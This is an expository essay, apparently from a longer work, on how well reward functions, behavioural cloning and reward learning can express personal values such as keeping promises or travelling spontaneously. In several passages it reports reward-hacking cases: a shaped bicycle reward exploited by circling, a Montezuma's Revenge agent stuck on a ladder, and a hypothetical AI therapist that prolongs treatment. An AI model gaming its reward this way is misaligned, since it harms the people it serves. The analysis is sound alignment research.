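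This makes cloning a good way to learn from the record. If the situations include what happened earlier, such as a promise or an arrival in town, a cloned policy can reproduce the order of events, which is hard to capture with a simple reward. It would look for Leo's bed after he arrives because that is when he looks.

Behavioural cloning copies faults as faithfully as good behaviour, because it treats every action as one to reproduce. Suppose Ruth visited her father on 47 of the last 50 Sundays. She missed one visit because she had flu, and two because she overslept after a party, which she was ashamed of. If the data include her health, the policy can connect the flu to the missed visit. It will also learn that Ruth sometimes misses visits after parties. Reward learning can allow for such mistakes.

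Engineers can reduce this by having the system always take the most probable action, which would remove a lapse that happens twice a year. But it would also remove sensible choices that are rare, such as Leo booking ahead on the one night a year when a festival has filled the town. And it would keep any regular fault. If Ruth turns on her father's television at four o'clock every week and wishes she didn't, the system would turn it on at four too.

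The record also includes no earlier Sunday with a flooded road, so a policy fitted only to Ruth has no example to follow. A language model can fill the gap because developers first train it to imitate text from a vast number of people, but it may fill it with what daughters in general do rather than what Ruth would do.

### How well models reproduce individuals

Social scientists have measured how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a model each transcript and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. The participants took the same surveys twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers.

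On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched about 69% of a person's answers, while participants matched about 81% of their own answers when asked again. The headline figure of 85% is the first number divided by the second. Simulations based only on demographic facts such as age and sex scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved accuracy considerably, but much of the score could be reached with demographic facts alone.

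Most of those questions concern opinions. Park and colleagues also used a standard personality questionnaire, which asks people whether they are reliable workers and whether they make plans and follow them through. Ruth and Leo would answer these differently, so the study did cover manner to some extent. But someone who has told an interviewer that he never plans will probably tick the matching box, and a model can predict that answer without being able to predict how he travels. The study came closer to measuring conduct with economic games, in which participants decided how to share or risk money. The simulations did less well on these games than on the personality questionnaire.

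Later work with *digital twins*, simulations of individual people built from many of their earlier answers, gave less encouraging results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged about 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in how people differ from one another and 0 would mean none. Detailed personal data helped predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to predict a given person's exact answers.

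The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. This matters for people who live in unusual ways, because a model can be right about most people while making the others seem more typical than they are. A twin of Leo with this tendency would be somewhat more flexible than the average traveller, but might still book most of his rooms.

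## What reward functions and other formal objectives can express

An engineer could write Ruth's dutifulness as a formal objective that a system can optimize and other engineers can check, instead of relying on a language model's reading of one sentence or on a simulation that makes her more typical than she is. In reinforcement learning, the standard objective is to maximize the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing such a sum. If he is right, some reward captures dutifulness and another captures spontaneity. Since 2021, several research groups have proved theorems about when such rewards exist.

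### What it takes to express a task

What a reward function can express depends partly on what it is required to do. If it only has to make one way of behaving the best one, and that behaviour follows a rule that specifies one action for each situation, then rewarding the agent for following the rule is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markovian reward can therefore express any task of this kind, which makes the question rather trivial under this definition.

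They therefore ask that the reward also rank all policies correctly, including the ones that fall short. A system rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must distinguish better failures from worse ones. Ruth's assistant needs the full ranking for a similar reason. On the Sunday when the road floods, she can't keep her promise, and the assistant has to know that an early phone call is better than silence.

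### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories. For each, it proves that there are tasks in some environments that no Markovian reward can express. One example is always moving in the same direction, whichever it is, on a grid where the system knows only its current position.

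A case from Ruth's life shows why. She wants to treat her nephews Tom and Sam alike. She may give both of them money on their birthdays or give neither of them any, but she thinks it unfair to give money to only one. Let the reward be a for giving to Tom and b for not giving to him, and let it be c and d for Sam. The two fair policies then score a + c and b + d, while the two unfair ones score a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the fair policies can't both score higher than both unfair ones. A reward can favour giving to both boys, or to neither, but it can't favour fairness itself. Abel and colleagues proved this for the opposite task, in which a system must act differently in two situations.

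They also checked whether such tasks are rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, usually with four situations and three actions, and tested whether a suitable reward existed for each set. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had none, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the problem isn't confined to a few contrived examples, but random sets can't show how often it affects tasks people care about. The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a known environment or establishes that none exists.

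### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds. They start from a person's preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and require the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
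- Transitivity: the preferences don't run in a circle.
- Independence: a preference for one prospect over another survives when the person mixes both with the same chance of a third.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Someone who refuses any risk of a broken promise, however small the risk or large the benefit, violates continuity. Skalse and Abate used a different argument to reach the related result that if a person has several rewards and puts one strictly first, no single Markovian reward can reproduce that ranking, except in degenerate cases. The same holds for someone who wants as many good evenings as possible while keeping something else above a minimum. A single reward can combine several rewards only as a fixed weighted sum.

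These four axioms guarantee a score for whole histories. To split the score into rewards for single steps, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of the resulting scores, it requires that for any event t and any continuation h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the event and γ(t), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the rest of the history counts after it. They proved that a Markovian reward represents someone's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

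Under the equation, an early event can add to the total or shrink the importance of what follows, but it can't reverse a preference about what follows. A promise can reverse such a preference. After a hard week, Ruth would rather rest than visit, unless she had promised to come. If the description of her Sunday leaves out the promise, her preferences violate the fifth axiom whatever the value of γ. This shows that the description is missing something she cares about, and I don't think it makes her irrational.

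### A promise needs a memory

The four worked cases below use definitions from these papers but are new derivations, not the papers' own results. Two are about Ruth's visits, one is about Leo's journeys and one is about Ruth's reasons.

A *reward machine* can represent the missing promise in the first case. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them as events occur. The reward for an event depends on the state the machine is in. Two states are enough to represent Ruth's standing promise.

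| State | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Ruth rests on Sunday | +1 | Free |
| Free | Ruth visits on Sunday | 0 | Free |
| Free | Ruth promises to come every Sunday | 0 | Promised |
| Promised | Ruth visits on Sunday | 0 | Promised |
| Promised | Ruth rests on Sunday | −10 | Promised |
| Promised | Her father releases her | 0 | Free |

No ordinary reward on "Sunday, rests" and "Sunday, visits" could do this, because resting would have to be worth more than visiting in one week and less in another. With the machine, "Sunday, free" and "Sunday, promised" are different situations, so the reward again depends only on the latest step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) likewise describes reward machines as enough memory to make a history-based reward Markovian, so that engineers can use standard learning algorithms. *Expressive Temporal Specifications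 for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves, for a related device, that a policy that is best for the enlarged situations is also best for the original objective, even though it uses only the present situation and the device's state.

So dutifulness about one promise is easy to express, because it adds only one yes-or-no entry to the file. Choosing the rewards is harder. The reward is 1 for a free Sunday at home and 0 for a kept promise, so a system that maximized Ruth's total would advise her never to promise anything. If the engineer instead sets the reward for each promised visit to 2, the system will encourage needless promises, as did the assistant that tried to maximize how many she kept. Ruth wants to keep the promises she has good reason to make, but the table doesn't specify which ones those are.

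### The fair-weather visitor

Suppose that another daughter, Nell, also promised to visit her father every Sunday, and always has. It never snows where they live, but if it did, Nell would stay at home and Ruth would still go.

The expected score of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ P(ξ | π) · U(ξ),

where the sum runs over all histories ξ, P(ξ | π) is the chance of each one under the policy, and U(ξ) is its score. Histories with snow have no chance of occurring under either woman's policy. In all other histories the two women act alike. Every history is therefore equally likely under both policies, and J is the same for both, whatever U may be. It doesn't help to let U depend on the whole history, or to describe outcomes comprehensively in Sen's sense, because the histories that occur are the same down to the last detail.

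Abel and colleagues include a case of this kind among their examples of tasks that no reward captures. Bowling and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because they assume that policies that produce the same histories are equally good. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing an objective, and its results imply that only two can separate Ruth from Nell. Both score or rank policies directly, so someone would have to state outright that Ruth's policy is better.

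In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit argues that goods such as friendship and honesty require people to provide a benefit across a range of possible circumstances, not only the actual ones. Someone who tells the truth today but would have lied if lying had been slightly more convenient gives the listener the truth but not honesty. Ruth's father and Nell's father have had the same number of visits, but only Ruth's father can count on her to come whatever the weather. If Pettit is right, a virtue consists partly in what a person would have done in other circumstances, so a score that depends only on what happens leaves out part of the virtue.

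Expected reward can still rank Ruth correctly above Nell if snow is unlikely rather than impossible. If snow has a 1% chance each Sunday and a missed visit lowers the score by 10, Ruth scores 0.1 more than Nell per week on average. But the size of this gap depends on the weather. It would shrink if both families moved further south, although Ruth would be just as dutiful there. An engineer could instead test each policy on simulated Sundays with snow, but this covers only the circumstances the engineer thinks of, and Pettit's range includes many that nobody would list.

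### What Leo could still do

Leo wants to be able to go up the side valley, even if he doesn't go. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this *modal*, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. In their example, a system should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does.

They define a modal reward as one that depends on the situation, the action and the rules for how the environment changes. Leo's modal reward might subtract a point whenever a booking makes every unplanned village unreachable. They prove that for any single known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way the modal reward does. But no ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's reference to what is possible makes no real difference.

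For Leo's assistant, this means that an engineer with this valley's map and bus timetable could list every situation from which Leo can still reach another village by evening and penalize the rest, but the list would be useless in the next country. Abel and colleagues found a similar obstacle for tasks in general, since a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. Skalse and Abate reasonably object that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the engineer doesn't know. They point to existing algorithms for certain modal tasks, such as avoiding side effects, and sketch one for a wider class. An assistant that travels with Leo would need an algorithm like these.

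A modal reward would still not distinguish Ruth from Nell. They differ in what each would do, but the reward depends on what the environment allows, and the roads are equally open to both women.

### Why no score on histories requires unpredictability

No expected score on histories can require Leo to be unpredictable if his choices can depend on everything that has happened so far. An engineer might try to impose that requirement to capture Leo's spontaneity, since nobody, including Leo, knows in January where he will be sleeping in June.

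Suppose Leo tosses a coin at every fork in the road. He could instead toss all the coins before he leaves home, write the results into a complete plan that covers every situation he might meet, and follow the plan. His chances of ending up in any given place stay the same. If plan d comes up with probability p(d), then his expected score is

J(π) = Σ p(d) · J(d),

which is an average of the scores of the fixed plans. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so at least one fixed plan does as well as the coin or better.

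This is true even of a score that rewards variety. Suppose Leo passes the same fork on two days and earns one point if he takes a different road each day. If he can't remember which road he took, always going left earns him nothing and tossing a coin earns him half a point on average, so randomness helps him. Once he can remember, he can earn the full point by following a fixed schedule, such as left on Monday and right on Tuesday.

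Engineers can change this with an *entropy bonus*, which pays a policy for spreading its chances over several actions. The bonus in each situation s is α · H, where

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s),

and α sets how much it counts. H is zero when the policy is certain to take one action, and highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose the right-hand road is worth 8 to Leo and the left-hand road 6. Without a bonus, he should always go right. With α at 2, his best policy is to go right about 73% of the time. He then earns about 7.5 from the roads and 1.2 from the bonus, or 8.6 after rounding, compared with 8 for always going right.

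The argument about fixed plans doesn't apply to the bonus, because the bonus depends on the chances Leo gave each road as well as on the road he took. Two travellers with identical diaries can therefore earn different totals. Subramani and colleagues call the general version *regularised RL*, in which an objective may include any function of the chances of each action. They proved that regularised RL and reward machines can each express some tasks that the other cannot.

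### Randomness is not spontaneity

An entropy bonus still rewards the wrong thing. Suppose that a stranger recommends one of two valleys each morning, each equally often, and Leo always follows the recommendation. Another traveller ignores the recommendations and tosses a coin. Both visit each valley on about half their days, but once we know the morning's recommendation, Leo's choice is certain and the other traveller's is not. The bonus therefore gives the traveller with the coin the maximum reward and Leo none.

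Leo is spontaneous because he lets what he meets on the way decide where he goes. A friend who had heard the stranger describe the village might have confidently predicted that Leo would go, and he would have been just as spontaneous. Only someone predicting his route three weeks earlier would have struggled. Leo would probably find an assistant tiresome if it sometimes sent him down the duller road to keep its choices varied.

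A measure of how far his choices depend on the day's news would come closer. In information theory, *mutual information* is the uncertainty about his choice before we know the news minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. With two equally likely valleys, Leo scores one bit, the highest possible value, and the man with the coin scores zero. But someone who obediently does whatever he is told also scores one bit. The measure does not capture why Leo follows a recommendation, which is that the village sounds interesting to him.

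### The same conduct for different reasons

Suppose that Ruth and the daughter who dreads her brother's reproaches would act alike in every situation on the engineer's list, including those that never arise. They then have the same policy. A formalism that scores or ranks policies takes only the policy as its input, so

if π₁ = π₂, then J(π₁) = J(π₂).

This applies to all 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compared, including the direct ranking that could put Ruth above Nell. Even an objective that covers everything people do or would do can't favour acting from duty over acting from fear when both lead to the same actions in every situation.

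In practice the two women would probably behave differently in some situation. If the brother moved abroad and stopped ringing, the frightened daughter might stop visiting. A ranking of policies could then distinguish the two women, as long as the engineer's list included his departure.

Even an assistant that gives the right advice in every listed situation needs to know a person's reasons, so that it can advise them in situations nobody listed. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose that the meaning of a goal is the ranking of policies it produces, and that rewards are only one way of writing the goal down. On this view, the two daughters may have the same goal. But Abel and Ho also observe that two descriptions with much the same meaning can differ in how useful they are. Someone who wants to eat out less could adopt the goal of cooking at home more, which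 is easier to plan from because it brings particular dishes to mind. Similarly, "I said I would" and "my brother will be angry" may lead to the same visits for years, but suggest different responses when Ruth's father asks whether she would mind coming on Saturdays instead.

### What a larger description costs

Defenders of reward can reply that in each of the four cases, the description of the situation just left something out. It can be expanded to include the promise, the fact that Ruth would have come through snow, and the chances Leo gave each road. Thoughts can also count as actions, so that Ruth's history includes a step at which she thinks "I said I would" and the frightened daughter's history does not. With these additions, ordinary rewards can distinguish between all the people in the examples.

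The reply is correct, and Bowling and colleagues give a general version of it. If someone's preferences over histories satisfy the four older axioms, one can define the reward for each step as the change it makes in the score of the history so far, without needing the fifth axiom. But computing such a reward can require remembering the entire past, which they note may be impossible for any system with limited resources.

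A machine that tracks whether each of Ruth's promises is open or settled needs twice as many states for every promise added. Ten promises require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and twenty require more than a million. A year of Sunday visits, each either made or missed, has 2⁵² possible records, or about 4.5 quadrillion. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are reasonable for a system to learn. Edelman and colleagues' complaint about impractically large state spaces is therefore fair for objectives that depend on Ruth's whole history, but not for those that depend on a single promise.

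Researchers have looked for more efficient forms of memory. An ordinary reward machine can't count without a limit, so one that tracks up to twenty open promises has no state for the twenty-first. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, remove this limit by building rewards from a language with its own memory, and show in experiments that it can handle tasks that involve counting. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with other summaries that a system can update as it goes. To judge a trip by its best evening, Leo's assistant would need to store only one number. The method doesn't directly support the median, which can't be computed from a running summary of fixed size. To judge a trip by its typical evening, measured by the median, the assistant would need a longer memory or an approximation.

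Engineers can also use something other than a single reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that reward is only one language for expressing goals, and suggests that researchers also consider constraints, attitudes to risk, logical formulas and open-ended goals. Abel and Ho's table of such languages shows why reward remains popular. Markovian rewards work well with dynamic programming, an efficient way of computing the best policy step by step, but some of the more expressive alternatives in the table either don't or aren't known to.

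Subramani and colleagues found that none of the 17 formalisms they compared is clearly best. Reward machines, regularised RL and linear temporal logic, which uses formulas built from words such as "always" and "until", can each express tasks that the other two cannot. The most expressive formalisms can express almost anything, including that Ruth's policy is better than Nell's, but the paper concludes that none of these is straightforward to optimize with current techniques. The results about expressiveness are proved, but the claim about optimization is closer to an informed judgement, since they did not study systematically how hard each formalism is to optimize. Most of their analysis covers only policies that depend on the present situation alone, which leaves out people who act on a promise they remember, unless the promise is already part of the situation.

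An assistant also can't observe some of the additions. Bowling and colleagues distinguish preferences over what the agent itself observes from preferences over what an outside designer observes. Ruth knows what she was thinking on Saturday night, so she has access to a history that includes her thoughts. Her assistant has access only to her visits, her messages and whatever she tells it. It may therefore be unable to compute the score for an objective that mentions her thoughts, even if that objective is well defined.

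The theorems also take the list of situations as given, but someone has to write it. If the engineer includes Ruth's promise but forgets that her father can release her from it, the assistant will keep sending her there every Sunday, even after he has told her she doesn't have to come.

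## Whether a learner can tell a valued way of acting from a means to an end

Engineers rarely write out the situations and rewards for each user by hand. They usually use reward learning, but the same behavior can fit very different rewards.

In a note published by Meaning Labs, Edelman gives the example of a machine watching him make coffee. He smells the beans, packs the ground coffee carefully into a Moka pot and whistles as he adjusts the flame. Another person might conclude that he enjoys making the coffee as well as drinking it. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine helps someone while working out a reward function that only that person knows. Edelman argues that a machine using this method has no particular tendency to reach the same conclusion, because the method treats smelling the beans like any other behaviour.

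### Two rewards for one cup of coffee

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose someone grinds coffee beans, brews the coffee and drinks it, and each step takes 1 unit of effort. Under reward A they want only the coffee, while under reward B they enjoy every step.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Grinding | 0 | 4 |
| Brewing | 0 | 3 |
| Drinking | 10 | 3 |
| Effort by hand | −3 | −3 |
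| Total by hand | 7 | 7 |
| Total with a one-step machine | 9 | 2 |

Without a machine, he can make coffee by hand or go without. Under both rewards, making it is the better choice, and so is carrying on at every stage. Watching him for a thousand mornings would therefore not help a learner choose between the two rewards.

Suppose he had a machine that ground and brewed at the press of a button, so that getting and drinking a cup counted as one step. The cup would be worth 10 − 1 = 9 under A, but only 3 − 1 = 2 under B. An assistant that had settled on A would buy the machine. If B were true, the value of his mornings would fall from 7 to 2, while the assistant would calculate a rise from 7 to 9.

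A learner that recorded him smelling the beans may have some reason to doubt A, because smelling them takes effort and brings no reward under A. Edelman's complaint therefore applies mainly to learners that ignore such details or attribute them to chance. But he might also smell the beans to check that they are fresh, which would make it another means to good coffee.

### Credit for progress

The two rewards are related in a way familiar from *reward shaping*, in which engineers add rewards for intermediate steps so that a system learns faster. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show how this can go wrong. A bicycle loses 1 for every step and gets 100 at its goal. If an engineer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, the bicycle gains 2 when it steps forward and loses 1 when it steps back. Each trip forward and back then gains 1, so the bicycle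 collects more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for heading towards its goal, rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and for every move from s to s′ add

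F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 1, the bicycle loses by coming back exactly what it gained by going forward. Ng and colleagues proved that additions of this form never change which policies are best. Apart from multiplying every reward by the same positive number, any other change might do so, unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

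Reward B is reward A with an addition of this form. Let the potential be 0 for whole beans, 4 for ground beans, 7 for brewed coffee and 0 once he has drunk it, and let γ be 1. The addition is 4 − 0 = 4 for grinding, 7 − 4 = 3 for brewing and 0 − 7 = −7 for drinking. Adding these to A's rewards of 0, 0 and 10 gives B's rewards of 4, 3 and 3.

The theorem holds in every environment, but the machine still separates A from B because B can be extended in two ways to a step that nobody has taken yet. If the 4 for grinding is credit for getting closer to coffee, using the machine brings all the credit at once, because it covers every step from beans to empty cup. The formula then adds 0 − 0 to A's 10, so the reward for using the machine is still 10. If the 4 is for the grinding itself, using the machine brings none of it, and he gets only the 3 for drinking. In a kitchen without a machine, the two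 interpretations produce the same numbers.

### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied which rewards a learner cannot tell apart even with unlimited data of a given kind. If the data are demonstrations by someone who usually, but not always, picks the better action, the learner cannot tell apart any two rewards that differ by a potential. No number of demonstrations in one kitchen can therefore separate A from B. Even more rewards fit if the person never makes a mistake, because mistakes show how much better one action is than another.

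This ambiguity is harmless as long as the assistant only makes coffee by hand in the same kitchen, where A and B lead to the same actions, but it matters when something changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, the learned reward for an action could be almost anything in a new environment where the action has different effects. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the situation an action leads to.

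Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, depending on what the person compares. Suppose he has to say whether it is better to be called away for the day just after grinding the beans or before he starts. Under A, grinding for nothing scores −1 and not starting scores 0. Under B, grinding scores 3, so his answer helps tell A from B. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons between fragments like these determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. Comparisons between whole mornings that all begin with whole beans would not distinguish A from B.

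Even the fragments can't determine the reward of a step that is impossible in the environment, as the machine's single step is in this kitchen. A learner that knew he got 4 from grinding would still have to assume that he wouldn't get it from pressing the machine's button. Most people would assume this automatically, but it isn't in the data.

The result about fragments also assumes that the person judges a fragment only by the rewards within it. A man who cares only about coffee might still prefer a fragment in which he grinds the beans before the phone rings, because they would be ready when he got back. The learner would then conclude that he enjoys grinding.

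### When a learner takes a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage mistaking a means for an end can do. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and chose them to be healthy.

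Their main example has three situations, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal, with rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M. To illustrate, suppose Leo is at home on a working day (0), on a crowded bus he hates (−1), or in a village he has never seen (M = 20). Each day he tries to get away, he has a 1-in-50 chance of succeeding. From the bus he can go on to the village or stay on the bus indefinitely. From the village he always returns home.

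A full round takes 52 days on average, with 50 at home, one on the bus and one in the village. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 a day. Staying on the bus earns −1 a day, which is the worst possible average.

Suppose Leo's assistant has learned the right rewards, except that it assigns the bus a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under these rewards, the round earns 21 in 52 days, or about 0.40 a day, while staying on the bus earns 1 a day, so an assistant that maximizes the learned reward will keep Leo on the bus permanently.

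The outcome depends on how often he can get away. If the chance is 1 in 15, a round takes 17 days and earns about 1.24 a day by the mistaken figures, so the assistant would still send him on to the village. The error becomes harmful once the chance falls below 1 in 19.

Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error *conflation* of reward and value. The value V of a situation is how much more than the usual reward someone can expect from there onwards if they act as well as possible. The bus has a low reward but a high value, since it leads to the village. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with V if

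c · r̂ + k = (1 − d) · r + d · V

for some positive c, some constant k and some d above 0 and up to 1. The number d is the degree of conflation. At 1, the learned reward consists entirely of value. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling or shifting all the rewards doesn't change which policies they favour.

In Leo's case, if we count home as zero, V is about 18.3 on the bus and 19.6 in the village. A degree of 0.1 gives the bus a reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.3, or about 0.93, which is close to the mistaken 1. Any degree above roughly 0.07 keeps him there.

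The paper's first theorem generalizes this. If M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough, the policy that is best under the learned reward earns the worst possible average. This holds no matter how low the degree of conflation is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum.

The second theorem explains how conflation arises. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count the value of where it ends, like the man who is glad to have his beans ground. If such people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations together, then with unlimited data the standard method learns value plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

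By the third theorem, a system trained this way on the three-situation example always ends up at −1 a day if M exceeds a threshold. With a 1-in-50 chance of getting away, the threshold is about 1.02, so the village would need to be only slightly better than an ordinary day.

The theorems about misalignment cover only this one example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. But they cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must use a ladder to reach a key. A system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that has learned to reward short periods of resisting a compulsion, which are a step in the treatment. It might repeat this step forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

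An assistant can make the same mistake with someone who does enjoy the steps. Suppose reward B is true of the man with the Moka pot, and he can throw ground beans away for a reward of −1. Grinding a batch and discarding it gives a reward of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so an assistant that maximized B would have him grind beans all morning. He would refuse, because he enjoys grinding beans for coffee he is going to drink. As with Ruth's promise, a reward with a little memory could fix this by counting only one grinding per pot.

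An assistant that can't distinguish a valued way of acting from a means to an end has no safe default. If it treats every step as a means, it will automate things a person loves doing, and if it treats every step as an end, it may prolong things they would rather get through.

In the course notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a proposed remedy in which the learner fits the reward and the value together, so it no longer has to explain anticipation as reward. This addresses the bad assumption behind the second theorem, though the notes include no test of how well it works. It also leaves the coffee problem largely unsolved. Under A, grinding earns −1 and leaves him with ground beans worth 8, while under B it earns 3 and leaves him with ground beans worth 4. Both sums are 7, so choices that start from whole beans still can't distinguish A from B. A choice between starting points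 could, because starting with ground beans instead of whole ones would leave him better off under A and worse off under B.

Van Roy adds that a person may divide situations differently from the system. A learner then has to find out how the person divides them as well as how much each is worth. For Ruth, that includes learning that a promised Sunday differs from a free one.

### Telling what someone values from what they get wrong

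Suppose the man gets the machine but keeps using the Moka pot. This looks like good evidence for B. Under the usual model of choice, with the reliability β set to 1, he would make coffee by hand on about 12% of mornings if A were true and on more than 99% if B were true. One morning with the pot should multiply a learner's odds of B over A by about eight, and two mornings by about 69.

But these figures rest on the assumption that his mistakes are independent from one morning to the next. If he hasn't read the manual, or reaches for the pot out of habit, he will make the same mistake every morning, and the learner will find out little more from ten mornings than from one.

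The model's formula depends on utility only through the product β · U(c), which stays the same if we reverse the signs of both β and U. The model therefore predicts the same behavior from a man who reliably gets what he wants and a man who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. This is an extreme version of the problem of separating a person's values from their errors, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied in 2018. We use what we already know about people to rule out that the coffee drinker hates coffee and fails to avoid it every day.

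Milder versions are harder to dismiss. Ruth's two missed Sundays after parties could be lapses, or they could show that she ranks a good party above her promise. A learner has to assume something about the mistakes she tends to make, and its conclusions about her values will depend on that assumption. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only if people choose the way the learner assumes, and that human demonstrations seldom match the standard models.

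### Whether language models pick out the value behind a choice

Language models might supply the missing knowledge about people, since they are trained on so much text about them. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested a related ability. They imagine a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, all these doctors practise family medicine. The assistant could learn that the user values making informed decisions, or only that the user likes family doctors.

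The benchmark creates this coincidence and then removes it. A model reads a series of one user's choices between AI agents. For example, the user might always prefer an agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would choose a formal agent that promotes justice or an informal one that avoids harm. The *deep value generalization rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the surface feature, and guessing would give 0.5.

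The values came from W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Ashkinaze and colleagues had a language model propose the surface features, and kept 20 that people rated as shallow, widely applicable and about equally attractive either way. The scenarios covered eight fields, including healthcare, finance and education.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.40. Forty examples worked no better than a handful, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Fidelity, the duty closest to Ruth's concern with keeping her word, had one of the lowest rates.

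Leo's assistant could make the same error. Suppose he has always chosen family guesthouses he found on the day over hotels he would have had to book. In a town where the only guesthouse requires a booking and the hotel takes walk-ins, a model that behaved as these nine did would usually book the guesthouse.

Two checks with human participants support the materials. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants which value a user preferred, the participants correctly predicted the user's choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another 210 trials, participants matched the options to the values and features they were meant to express with 98% accuracy. But participants didn't have to work out the value from a series of choices, as the models did, so we don't know how well people would do on that task.

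A model that follows the surface feature also isn't making a logical mistake, because the examples support both readings equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the perfect overlap as a worst case, and in ordinary life some choices would usually fit only one reading. The stronger evidence against the models is that the average rose only to 0.33 when the prompt told them to go by the deeper value. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they wrote more about the surface features.

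All nine models predate mid-2025, and no published study seems to have run the benchmark on newer ones. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a current assistant would do, but they show that neither greater size nor more examples helped these models.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained copies of four open models, each copy on a single value from a list of 66 drawn from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how its conduct shifted on the other values. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these shifts (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted them much better (0.45). The study examined models' own conduct, not how they represent a user, but it suggests that a developer can't tell from the wording of two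 values how a model will connect them.

### Changed circumstances, offers and questions

A learner can look for situations where the possible explanations predict different choices. Skalse and colleagues' results suggest that combining data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity, and they cite two earlier groups who found this for behaviour across different tasks. Leo's assistant would learn more from one town where only the hotel has unbooked rooms than from another dozen guesthouses, though it may have to wait a long time for such a town. The support for combining environments is mathematical and depends on a correct account of people's mistakes.

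The learner can create the circumstances itself by offering to take over part of a task. Accepting ready-ground beans that make equally good coffee would raise the coffee drinker's total from 7 to 8 under A and lower it from 7 to 4 under B. His responses to offers for single steps also show which step he cares about. If he takes the ground beans but turns down the machine, he probably likes brewing.

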